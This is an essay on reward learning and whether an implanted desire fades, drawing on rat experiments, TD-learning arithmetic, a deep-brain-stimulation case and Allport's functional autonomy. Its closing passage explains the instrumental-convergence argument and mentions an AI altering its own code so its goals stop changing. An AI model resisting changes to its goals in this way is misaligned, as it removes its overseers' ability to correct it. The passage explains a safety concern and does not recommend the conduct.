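### A hated lever becomes attractive

The premise that only reward changes what attracts an animal can be tested without telling the subject anything. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with an unpleasant taste. Every time the lever slid out of the wall, with a distinctive sound, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came with a different sound and signaled sugar water, and a third lever signaled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

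After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third lever. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see a lever as attractive, but this can't explain why only the salt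 lever became more attractive.

None of the rats had yet tasted the strong salt solution while short of sodium. When they tasted it later that day, they showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, 40 times as often as before. Some days later, their sodium levels were back to normal and the lever became partly repellent again, although they hadn't tasted the solution since.

TD learning in its plain form can't produce this result. As Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases*, it predicts that the rats would go on avoiding the lever until the salt arrived and turned out to be unexpectedly good, and would then come round to it slowly. They propose a small change to the theory. The brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and adds them up according to what the body needs at that moment:

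total value = (need for food × learned food value) + (need for water × learned water value) + ...

Suppose a rat has learned that one corner of its cage is worth 6 in food and 2 in water. If it is hungry but not thirsty, with a need of 1 for food and 0 for water, the corner is worth 6. If it is thirsty but not hungry, the corner is worth 2. The total changes immediately, while the learned values stay the same. For the salt lever to go from repellent to attractive, the need for salt has to go from negative to positive.

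Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In this formula, a cue's present pull is roughly its learned value plus the logarithm of κ, a number that represents the current state of the brain's motivation system. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the lever's learned value is −5 and a shortage of salt raises the logarithm of κ to 8, the lever's pull becomes +3.

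Such changes can also make a cue less appealing, which is what matters for the cloud-watcher. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained rats to associate a cue with food and then let them eat their fill. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats had not yet experienced it with food they no longer wanted.

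So the premise is false as it stands, because a learned attraction can appear, disappear and reverse without any new reward. The optimist's argument needs the narrower premise that new information can't change such an attraction the way a shortage of salt can.

### Rats that had to taste first

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the salt study. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) tested whether a rat that has learned to work for a drink while thirsty will work less once it is no longer thirsty. Common sense and older theories of motivation suggest that it will.

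For six days, 32 rats alternated between being thirsty, after 22.5 hours without water, and having as much water as they wanted. Half of them tried a flavoured sweet drink on their thirsty days, and the other half tried it on the other days. Then all of them learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. After the last training session, half of each group got free access to water. The next day, the experimenters counted each rat's lever presses over 30 minutes. No drinks came, so the rats had only their earlier experience to go on.

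| State when the rat first tried the drink | State in the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty kept working for it after their thirst had gone. They pressed more than the thirsty rats, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the rats that had already had the drink without being thirsty pressed less. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal must directly experience how good something is in a given state before that state affects how hard it works for it.

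In a further experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not. When they were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that had produced the drink they had tried without thirst. They therefore knew which action led to which drink, so their persistence in the earlier experiment was not simple confusion.

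Lopez and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to the poisoned brownies. Balleine and Dickinson gave rats an aversion to the flavour of a food they had been working for. The rats kept working just as hard for the food, though they would not have enjoyed it, and worked less only after they had come across it again.

### How Byrnes reconciles the two results

In one experiment the rats seemed to know that salt would be good before they had tried it in their new state, but in the other they seemed not to know that a drink would be less good. Byrnes explains the difference by adding a second kind of learned prediction to his theory. The value function covers a whole plan and can look far ahead. The brain also makes many narrower predictions about the body, such as "I am about to taste salt". These predictions go to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitor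 the body's state and contain fixed rules. One rule is that whatever the animal is doing is good if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive.

In the salt study, salt had always followed the lever within seconds, so the sight of the lever set off a strong prediction of salt, which triggered the innate rule. In the drink study, a rat had to press the lever, walk to an opening in the wall and push through a flap before it could drink. Byrnes thinks predictions about the body become very weak over even a few seconds and a few extra steps. When the rat was considering the lever, only the value function guided its choice, and that function had learned the drink's value entirely from experience while thirsty.

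A detail from Balleine's earlier work with food supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get at the food. Their lack of hunger affected them straight away when they were close to the food.

Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate a watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find another watermelon. He began to feel ill only when he came near the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The idea of watermelon had still appealed to him from a distance because the value function did not yet reflect his new aversion.

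Byrnes holds this explanation tentatively. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, he first suggested that the brain rewards a salt-starved rat for imagining salt. Commenters objected that the mere idea of salt shouldn't be rewarding, so he proposed instead that the reward depends on a growing expectation of salt. He has since marked the essay as out of date. He also admits that the rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt and learned from their ordinary food that salt was good at such times, though this is not his main guess.

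Robinson and Berridge instead emphasize that the rats had a distinctive cue, which the brain's motivation system can make attractive directly, whereas an animal deciding how to act relies on its memory of what the action brought in the past. On both accounts, a change in the cloud-watcher's bodily state should affect her glance at a streak of cirrus in the window before it affects her plan to drive to the hill on Saturday, because the cirrus is both close at hand and a cue, while the plan is neither.

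### Why news is not like a shortage of salt

In the salt study, the drugs acted on the rats' bodies, and innate circuits responded to the result without the rats learning any fact. Learning a fact doesn't normally affect those circuits in this way. Someone whose doctor tells her that her sodium is low may swallow a salt tablet because she trusts the doctor, and still find it revolting.

The cloud-watcher's desire also doesn't depend on a bodily need that the confession could change. In Millidge and colleagues' formula, the value of the salt lever changed because the need for salt did. The value of looking at clouds came from a device that, as far as Byrnes describes it, works the same way whether she is hungry, tired or full. Rats had reason to evolve a rule about salt, since a lack of it can kill them, but people have had no occasion to evolve one about desires that come from a radio-controlled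 implant.

The drink study makes it look even less likely that her desire would end immediately. The rats' bodies had changed, but they kept working as before until they had tasted the drink in the new state. If a real change in need can leave an action unchanged, it would be surprising if a sentence from a stranger regularly had more effect. But nobody can tell a rat that it has an implant, and people can imagine the results of a plan in much more detail than rats can, as they do when they read the sign and leave the brownies alone. The rat experiments are evidence about the part of her desire that doesn't depend on such reasoning.

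The confession could still affect her body indirectly. If it made her feel sick, she would be like Dickinson on the morning after the wine. At home, she might look forward to the hill as much as ever, and start to feel ill only when she got there and looked up.

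## Whether the desire fades once the implant is off

Suppose the cloud-watcher's desire survives the experimenter's confession, and the experimenter then switches the device off for good. Looking at a cloud now brings her only whatever pleasure the sky gives by itself. The optimist in *Self-dialogue* doesn't commit himself on what happens next, but anyone can calculate a prediction from the theory behind his view.

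### A worked example

The simple form of TD learning from the earlier arithmetic fits on a single line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value she puts on looking at clouds, r is the reward that a look brings, and α (alpha) is the fixed fraction. After each look, the result on the right replaces the old V.

If α is again 0.1, but each press of the button is worth 1 and V starts at 0, then V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n rewarded looks. That is about 0.65 after ten looks and 0.96 after thirty.

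With the device off, r is 0, so each look lowers V by a tenth of its current value. V falls from 0.96 to 0.86, then to 0.78.

She also likes crosswords, which are worth 0.3 to her, and she always does whichever of the two she values more. After eleven unrewarded looks, V is slightly above 0.3, so she looks at the clouds once more. The twelfth look lowers V to 0.27. From then on she does crosswords, and V stays at 0.27 because she no longer looks at clouds.

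In the model, more than a quarter of the desire is left, although anyone watching her would say it had gone. She would go back to the window if she ran out of crosswords and had nothing better to do.

### Experience, not time

Under this rule, V changes only when she looks at the sky, so how quickly the desire fades depends on how often she looks. If she looks up five times a day, she reaches the twelfth look on the third day. If she looks up once a month, it takes a year. If she never sees the sky again after the confession, V stays at 0.96 for the rest of her life.

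If the experimenter leaves the device on, V stays close to 1 and nothing fades.

A better pastime can preserve the old desire. Suppose someone teaches her chess, which is worth 0.8. After two unrewarded looks at clouds, V falls to 0.78, just below the value of chess, so she stops looking and V stays there. She has given up clouds much sooner than in the first example, but nearly all of her desire for them is intact. If her chess partner moves away five years later, she still values clouds well above crosswords and goes back to the window. A friend would think the desire had faded and returned, but it stayed the same while she preferred chess.

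Byrnes notes in *Self-dialogue* that an agent with unlimited time in a finite world would normally end up with a value function that predicts reward perfectly. An implanted desire couldn't outlast its reward in that agent, because the agent would keep trying everything, including the thing it was made to want, and would learn that the reward had stopped. People don't have unlimited time, and they rarely retry things they have stopped choosing.

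### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't include beliefs, so the confession alone doesn't affect it. A real person who hears that the button no longer works might expect less from her next look before she takes it, and instructions can speed up extinction in people.

The all-or-nothing choice is also unrealistic. Clouds are overhead whether or not she goes to the window, and she will sometimes glance up on the way to the bus. Ten such glances would lower V from 0.27 to 0.09. A person who occasionally picks the worse option therefore unlearns more of the desire than one who always picks the better option.

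Other changes to the example, each starting from the original version, give these results:

| Change | Unrewarded looks before she prefers crosswords |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 300 rewarded looks in training, not 30 | 12 |
| The experimenter rewarded only every other look | about 5 |
| The sky is worth 0.2 to her by itself | 20 |
| The sky is worth 0.35 to her by itself | she never does |

The last row may matter most in practice. The implant has made her look at the sky often enough to find out whether she likes it, and if she likes it more than crosswords, she will keep looking for the rest of her life. The implant's effect would then be similar to that of a friend who persuades a reluctant person to try the opera.

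The row about 300 looks is hard to believe. After thirty looks, V is so close to its ceiling that further training adds almost nothing, so the rule predicts that a desire built up over ten years of cloud-watching would fade as fast as one built up over a few weeks. But after ten years, looking up might be a habit, which the rule doesn't represent. Experiments on rats also cast doubt on the row about every other look.

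### Rats that worked for a current

In 1953, at McGill University, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain can be rewarding. According to Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward*, an electrode had missed its target in one of Olds's rats, and the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. Olds then taught it to press a lever for more. He and Milner published the discovery in 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. NeuWrite West's summary of the work, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, describes an acquisition period, in which the rats learned, and an extinction period.

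The behaviour hardly fades while the current stays on. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that rats given an hour a day at the pedal usually kept pressing at the same rate throughout months of testing. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. This agrees with the rule's prediction for a device left on.

Rats typically stop pressing the lever soon after the current is turned off, which Shizgal counts among the most striking features of the phenomenon. Much of this speed seems to come from how the experiments were set up, so it may not show that an implanted desire like the cloud-watcher's is unusually fragile.

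A rat that presses for food has to walk to a feeder and eat, while a rat that presses for current gets it instantly. In *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, Panksepp (1967) removed this delay by fitting rats with a tube that squirted chocolate milk into the mouth at each press. These rats learned to press in three and a half minutes at most, whereas rats that got the milk from an ordinary dipper needed at least 18 minutes. But when the milk stopped, hungry rats with the tube pressed about as persistently as hungry rats with the dipper, so instant reward alone did not make them give up quickly.

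Panksepp found that hunger made rats press more after the milk stopped. In the first fifteen minutes without milk, the same eight rats with tubes pressed an average of 149 times when hungry and 56 times when they had free access to food. A well-fed rat presses for milk because it tastes good, not because it needs food, and in this respect it resembles most rats that work for current. The cloud-watcher has no bodily need for clouds either, so her desire might fade quickly if she keeps looking and nothing happens.

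The other cause Panksepp discusses is monotony. He cites experiments by the psychologist L. J. Herberg, who found that rats gave up sooner partly because their training had been a long, unvarying series of rewards. Herberg also found that rats gave up faster each time they went through extinction. The update rule is misleading about monotony. It predicts that someone rewarded for every other look will stop sooner, because her V was lower to begin with. Animals trained on occasional rewards usually keep going longer, apparently because they are used to runs of failures. (Panksepp expected this in one of his own experiments and didn't find it.) An experimenter who often forgot to press the button might therefore leave behind a weaker but more persistent desire than one who pressed it for every cloud.

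In 1962 Howarth and Deutsch doubted that the rats were unlearning anything. They argued that a rat's pressing for current declines with the time since the last stimulation, no matter how many unrewarded presses it makes. On their view, each burst of current leaves a short-lived urge for another, which fades by itself. If they are right, fading does depend on elapsed time, and the cloud-watcher would lose interest even in the mine.

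Panksepp tested whether the same thing happens with milk. In some sessions he put an opaque sheet between the rat and the lever for the first two minutes after the milk stopped.

| Rats | Presses in the last 13 minutes, after two minutes behind the sheet | Presses in the last 13 minutes, with no sheet | Presses in all 15 minutes, with no sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 102 | 26 | 92 |
| Well fed | 35 | 22 | 57 |

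After the wait, once the sheet was gone, hungry rats pressed as much as rats that had just begun extinction. Well-fed rats pressed less after the wait, and Panksepp took this as a sign that they had lost some motivation without pressing. He had only three well-fed rats in each condition, though, and 35 presses is about halfway between no loss and the loss he would expect if time alone caused it.

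The maze experiments in Olds count against the idea that the desire fades through the passage of time alone. Over several days, hungry rats ran through a maze to a pedal that gave them current. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had received no current since the previous day, so a leftover urge could not explain their speed; they had learned that the pedal was worth reaching. There may still be a short-lived urge on top of the learning, since Panksepp mentions that Olds's rats ran more slowly at the start of a day than at the end of the day before, while rats running for food did not.

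A short-lived urge could explain why one look leads the cloud-watcher to take another while the button is active, but it could hardly explain why she goes to the window on Monday morning if the last press was on Saturday.

The rats had learned to value an action. She may also have come to find the sight of clouds attractive, as a cue that goes with the reward, and the rats' behavior doesn't settle what happens to that part of her desire. Researchers got conflicting results when they paired a sound or a light with brain stimulation and then tested whether rats would work for the sound or light alone. Panksepp lists one success with a tone, one failure with a light, and a later attempt to repeat both procedures that found no effect with either. Further work suggested that the effect depends on the right bodily drive, such as hunger, during training.

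### If the device supplies the surprise

In the account so far, the button supplies r, the reward. Shizgal describes another possibility, which Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed in the 1990s, and calls the rat on this account "the victim of a hallucination of value". The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the term in brackets, r − V, which is the reward an animal gets minus the reward it expected. Electrical stimulation makes these neurons fire, so it might supply r − V directly. The brain would then register more reward than expected every time, no matter how much it had learned to expect.

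Each press then adds 0.1 to V, whatever V already is. After 30 looks V is 3, and after 300 it is 30. Once the device is switched off and normal learning resumes, V takes 22 unrewarded looks to fall from 3 to below the value of a crossword, and 44 to fall that far from 30. Longer training would now make the desire last longer, and the cloud-watcher would have valued clouds far above anything she had ever naturally enjoyed.

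Shizgal objects that values in a real brain can't rise forever, so weak and strong stimulation should both end up at the maximum, and an experienced rat should have no preference between them. But experienced rats keep choosing the stronger current. One possible explanation is that the electrodes reach the dopamine neurons indirectly. As the rat comes to expect the stimulation, another signal could then cancel more and more of the response until no surprise is left. The simple rule would then hold again. Shizgal expects this cancelling to work much less well for light, which can drive suitably modified dopamine neurons directly. So whether the cloud-watcher's desire has a natural limit depends on where in her reward system the experimenter put the device.

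### Why an extinguished desire can come back

Even if the cloud-watcher looks up a hundred times without reward and V falls to almost nothing, her desire may return. Psychologists know of three ways in which an extinguished response comes back:

- Spontaneous recovery. The response reappears after a rest, with no new reward. She ignores the sky all week and finds herself at the window on Sunday.
- Renewal. She loses interest at home, then visits the room with the mirror and wants to look up again, because she never had an unrewarded look there.
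- Reinstatement. The reward comes once by itself and revives the response. The device misfires while she is washing up, and afterwards clouds look inviting.

Panksepp measured spontaneous recovery in his milk-drinking rats. Two days after the extinction session, he put them back in the box for five minutes, still without milk. The hungry rats pressed the lever 52 times on average and the well-fed ones 16 times. They pressed about as often per minute as they had during extinction, although by then they had learned that the lever did nothing.

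He then gave them two free squirts of milk. Five of seven well-fed rats went back to the lever within a minute. Rats that work for current also often need a free burst before they will start. Panksepp's results suggest this is because the lever keeps its learned value when need is low, but that value isn't enough to get the animal moving.

The update rule can't produce any of this, because it keeps only one number for the value of looking. Once experience has lowered that number, the rule has no record of how high it used to be. The usual explanation is that extinction adds new learning and erases much less of the old than it seems to. Suppose the cloud-watcher keeps her original 0.96 and separately learns that looking is no longer worth as much, an adjustment of −0.69. The total is 0.27, as before. If the adjustment is tied mainly to her own window, it doesn't apply in the room with the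 mirror, where the total is 0.96 again. If it weakens with time faster than the original learning does, the desire recovers by itself.

The single number does account for a related effect, quick relearning. At first, she needed four rewarded looks at clouds before she chose them over crosswords, and those looks had to happen by chance because she had no reason yet to prefer clouds. After extinction, V is 0.27, and one accidental look with the button live raises it to 0.34, which is enough for her to choose clouds again.

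Someone who wants to be rid of an implanted desire should therefore try to unlearn it in many places. She should look at clouds from the window, from the hill and, if she can bear it, from the experimenter's room. Removing the device also protects her better than switching it off, because a device left in her head can misfire.

### The man who liked Johnny Cash

The closest human case to the cloud story comes from Amsterdam. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a man of about sixty who had had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, the part of the reward system mentioned earlier. The stimulation ran continuously, and within months his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild.

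Mr. B. had never cared much about music. He liked Dutch songs, the Beatles and above all the Rolling Stones, and his taste had hardly changed in decades. About half a year after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulators ran out of power or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites.

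According to Mantione and colleagues, Mr. B.'s old taste in music returned immediately when the battery died. The update rule predicts a slower change. He had enjoyed Johnny Cash songs for months or years by then, so he should still have valued them highly at first, then lost interest over a dozen or so disappointing songs.

The likely reason is that the stimulator sustained his preference, while the cloud-watcher's implant taught her one. His electrodes ran all day, whatever he was listening to, so they didn't reward him more for playing Johnny Cash than the Rolling Stones. The current seems to have changed how music affected him in a way that made Cash suit him best. When the current stopped, that effect ended, and so did the preference. He is more like the salt-starved rats from the earlier experiment than the rats at the lever, because the salt-starved rats' attraction to the salt lever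 also depended on the state of their bodies and weakened when that state passed.

The experimenter's device, which rewards only her looks at clouds, is built to teach. The desire it taught should remain when the device is switched off, and should fade only as she looks at clouds and gets no reward. To test whether the device taught the desire or was sustaining it, the experimenter could switch it off and watch her on the first morning. If she walks to the window as usual, the device taught her the desire. If she has no wish to go, and the wish returns when he switches the device back on, before any press, the device was sustaining it.

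The implant might have taught her the urge to go to the window, while its current produced the pleasure she felt there each time. On the first morning with the implant off, she would go to the window as eagerly as ever, and her settled choice to go would be unchanged, but she would no longer enjoy looking at the sky.

Learning may still have played a part in Mr. B.'s case. He always enjoyed Johnny Cash with the stimulator on, and an animal often shows what it has learned only in the state in which it learned it. If that happened here, his brain kept the learned value of the songs when the battery died but couldn't use it until the current returned. Mantione and colleagues also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that he may have liked the songs because they matched his new idea of himself. He felt so much more confident after treatment that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and he said that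 walking up and down to the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. A single case can't show which explanation is right, and nobody secretly switched off his stimulator to see whether he would notice.

Two details of Mr. B.'s case are still relevant to the cloud-watcher. First, he knew about his implant from the start and even remarked that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with it, yet he still enjoyed the music. He had agreed to the operation and was grateful for it, though, so he had none of her reasons for anger. Second, his liking for the Rolling Stones returned in full after years in which he had hardly played them, as the update rule predicts for something a person has stopped trying.

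### Whether adults outgrow their early training

Rat experiments that last an afternoon are weak evidence about what people want decades after their training ends. The most common long-running case is childhood. Parents praise and punish a child for years, and most of that stops when the child leaves home. If learned desires fade when their reward ends, the parents' influence should fade too.

Byrnes argues that the desire mostly fades once the implant is off. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts two accounts of how people learn from reward. In the "learn-then-get-stuck" account, a child picks up patterns of thought and behaviour and keeps them for life. In the "continuous learning" account, which Byrnes thinks is generally right for humans, a person keeps adjusting to whatever is rewarding now. She behaves one way with her parents because it works with them, another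 way with friends, and another as an adult at work.

His main evidence is that adult personality depends considerably on genes and very little on how parents raised the child, at least outside cases of serious abuse and neglect. He says, from memory, that parents influence how children behave at home but that the effect fades when the children grow up. He adds that whole societies change their minds. Americans came to accept gay marriage, and people who had never wanted a mobile phone now carry one everywhere.

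He attributes this to what he calls "shaking the jar". Over a long life people move house, change jobs, fall in love and meet new kinds of people, so they try many ways of living, at least briefly. They find the ones that suit their innate rewards, including some that their upbringing had hidden or made unattractive. In the worked example, shaking the jar gets a person away from an option she would otherwise choose forever. A reader of the essay replied that the space of possible lives is so large that someone who starts in one region may not reach the others within a lifetime.

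The evidence from parenting is weaker than it looks, because Byrnes gives another reason why parents have little lasting effect, which is that they never controlled the child's rewards very well. A child may find defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, perhaps thousands of times a day, and each reward reinforces exactly the thought that caused it. Parents praise a few times a day, can't see what the child is thinking, sometimes reward a child who has misbehaved without being caught, and may find that their praise is unwelcome. If Byrnes is right, many of the desires parents tried to instil never took hold, so their absence in adults doesn't show that desires fade. The experimenter can't see her thoughts either, but his reward works every time and follows every look, so he has none of the parents' other problems.

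The social changes don't show much about whether desires fade, either. People who took up mobile phones gained a desire but may not have lost one. People may change their minds about gay marriage because they form a new belief or meet a gay couple, and neither resembles a reward that has stopped.

Byrnes names childhood phobias and regional accents as exceptions to continuous learning, but phobias fit the update rule quite well. A man who is afraid of dogs crosses the street when he sees one, so he keeps learning from other experiences but never has the harmless encounters that would correct his fear.

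Sometimes even the encounters don't help. Byrnes cites the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay on "trapped priors", expectations so strong that they distort the experience meant to test them. The man meets a friendly dog and feels terrible because he expected to. The same could happen with a pleasant expectation. If looking at clouds with the device off feels 80% as good as the cloud-watcher expects, each look lowers V by only 2%, and she needs 58 looks instead of 12 before she prefers crosswords. If looking felt exactly as good as she expected, V would never fall.

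Accents are different because people use them every day and have many chances to change them. Someone who moves from Glasgow to London may keep her accent for fifty years, although nobody there rewards it. This shows that some early learning survives constant use without its original reward, and cloud-watching might survive in the same way if it became automatic enough. But an accent is more a skill than a desire, so it doesn't refute Byrnes's view of what people want.

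Studies of twins and other siblings give the best evidence on how long the effects of experience last. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, combined 24 studies that followed 21,057 sibling pairs over time. By comparing pairs who share more genes with pairs who share fewer, they estimated how much of the stability in personality comes from genes and how much from environment.

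Personality becomes more stable with age. One analysis found that the correlation between people's personality scores seven years apart rises from 0.3 in early childhood to 0.6 by early adulthood and 0.7 later on. Genes contribute a moderate, fairly constant amount to this stability throughout life. The environment contributes almost nothing in early childhood but a moderate amount in adulthood, so it accounts for most of the increase.

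This supports Byrnes's view of small children, whose experiences seem to have little lasting effect on their personalities. It counts against him for adults, because the effects their environment has had on them by age forty tend to last. The cloud-watcher is presumably an adult, so Byrnes's argument about outgrowing one's parents may not apply to her.

But Briley and Tucker-Drob also point out that adults' lives become steadier. A person who keeps the same job, marriage and friends for twenty years keeps getting the same rewards, and her personality may be stable for that reason alone. In the cloud story, this would be like the experimenter never switching the device off. Mr. B.'s taste for the Rolling Stones may have lasted forty years for the same reason. Mantione and colleagues cite research showing that musical tastes formed in youth tend to last for life, but people keep getting enjoyment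 from a favourite song each time they play it. Researchers would have to follow people whose rewards had stopped to find out whether an adult's learned desire outlives its reward. Measures of broad traits such as sociability would probably miss a desire as specific as a fondness for clouds.

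## Whether the desire can last indefinitely

With the implant off, the update rule lowers the value of looking at clouds every time the cloud-watcher looks. Her desire can last for the rest of her life only if something offsets or prevents that decline. She might find other rewards in clouds, or deliberately protect the desire. Her brain might also stop learning in the situations where she would otherwise lose the desire.

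### New reasons to look up

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives regularly outlive whatever produced them, which he called functional autonomy. In his account, a motive grows out of an earlier one and then sustains itself, and any remaining link to the earlier motive is "historical, not functional".

In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work no longer brings him praise or security and may cost him money. In a third, a student takes a subject because it is compulsory and stays absorbed in it for life.

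The banker's longing for the sea is weaker evidence than it seems, because the update rule also predicts that it would last. He no longer goes to sea, so he has had no disappointing voyages to weaken it. The workman is better evidence because he does careful work every day without the old rewards. Allport also cites industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended. Ending the incentive is close to switching off the implant, but Allport gives no figure for how long the faster pace lasted.

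Allport's animal evidence has the same limitation. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats began scratching and cleaning them. He repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the start, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Allport notes that the experiment does not show whether the habit was permanent.

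The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If a habit can become a motive, he asked, why don't people feel an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed as they get better at it? Allport replied that only an unfinished skill motivates. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Interests such as art, science and love can last for life because nobody completes them.

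If Allport is right, whether the cloud-watcher's desire lasts depends more on what she does with the clouds than on how long she has been watching them. Just gazing at them leaves her nothing to finish, but learning to forecast the weather from them or photographing rare formations could occupy her for decades.

But her motive may still depend on reward, just from a different source. The workman no longer earns praise, but he may feel proud of a clean joint and ashamed of a bad one. If so, his own feelings still reward him for every careful job.

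Keller and Schoenfeld's behaviourist textbook *Principles of Psychology* (1950) explains such cases by secondary reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding because it has accompanied a reward. In one experiment it describes, hungry rats press a bar for food and get a mild electric shock with every pellet. After an hour, the experimenter stops both the food and the shocks, and the rats gradually stop pressing. When the shocks alone return, the rats usually start pressing much faster. The shocks have become rewarding only because they used to come with food, though to an uninformed bystander the rats would seem to enjoy them.

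Similarly, the creak of the cloud-watcher's chair by the window might reward her for a while after the implant is off. But a borrowed reward like this is also subject to extinction. In the discussion under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that soon unlearns its response to the smell of cheese if no cheese follows. A desire can last indefinitely only if its new reward does not depend on the old one.

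Friends could provide such a reward. Suppose the cloud-watcher has joined a group that meets on the hill, and their company makes each look worth 0.4. With the implant off, the value of looking falls from 0.96 towards 0.4 but stays above the 0.3 she puts on crosswords, so she keeps going to the hill. If the group then breaks up, she prefers crosswords after three looks by herself. A fully independent motive would also survive the loss of the group.

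She may also have stopped wanting clouds without realising it. Friends are easy to notice, and credit assignment may give them most of the credit, as it does the cookie in the Cookie Story. She would then go to the hill as often as before, but to see her friends. Pride in recognising a rare cloud is harder to separate from clouds, because she has to look at them to feel it.

Allport later narrowed his claim. Connelly (1973), in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory*, a thesis on Allport's long debate with the philosopher Peter Bertocci, describes the 1961 version, which distinguishes two forms of functional autonomy. In the "perseverative" form, an activity that began for one reason keeps itself going, at least for a time, as in routines and addictions. In the "propriate" form, which Allport considered much more important, an interest or value has become part of a person's idea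 of herself and influences what she notices and remembers.

Allport also listed motives that are not autonomous, including reflexes, simple drives, habits and some neuroses, although in 1937 he had used phobias and nervous tics as evidence for his principle. He admitted that no simple test shows whether a motive is autonomous, and that psychologists would not fully understand how autonomy arises until they knew more about the brain. According to Connelly, his basic explanation was that autonomy is part of the purposive nature of human beings, which does little more than restate the claim.

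By this later standard, an automatic glance at the sky would not count as autonomous, but cloud-watching that had become part of who she is might. The confession threatens this second kind of desire most, because if she thinks of herself as someone with a natural love of the sky, she now has reason to doubt it. Her friendships and her knowledge are safer, because her friends are still good company and what she has learned about cirrus is still true.

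Allport did not expect a motive to end when its owner learned where it came from. He writes of neurotic symptoms, "Merely disclosing their roots does not change their independent activity." His example is the writer William Ellery Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a fright that a locomotive had given him in early childhood. Leonard could then explain why he had once been afraid, but not why he still was. This supports the optimist's view that the desire would survive the confession. The comparison is limited, though, because a phobia makes its owner avoid the experiences that might cure it, whereas a fondness for clouds leads its owner to look at clouds.

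### Guarding the desire

The cloud-watcher might also try to keep her desire by avoiding experiences that she foresees would change it. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. He has always avoided cigarettes, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he smoked, he might find it rewarding, and TD learning would then make him want to smoke again. A person can use this strategy only if she understands how experience changes her desires well enough to foresee the change.

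Before the confession, the cloud-watcher had no reason to expect that clouds would ever become dull. Now she can foresee it and decide what to do. She can refuse to try the experimenter's button, in case it makes her care about nothing else. But the greatest threat to her desire is looking at clouds with the implant off, and if she avoids that to protect the desire, she will never satisfy it.

She could compromise by looking once a year. In the worked example, she would then still prefer clouds to crosswords for about twelve years. She could also ask the experimenter to leave the device on, because she wants to go on loving clouds rather than because she wants the device's signal.

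Few people would go to this trouble for a pastime, but AI safety researchers have a general argument that an agent with goals about the future will try to protect them:

1. The agent wants the world to be a certain way in the future.
2. It judges each plan by whether the plan would help to bring that about.
3. It foresees that if it stopped wanting this future, it would stop working towards it.
4. A plan that would change what it wants therefore seems bad to it.

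The argument applies to almost any such goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would have reason to do the same thing. Byrnes gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed. An AI might protect its goals more directly, by altering its own code so that its desires stopped changing.

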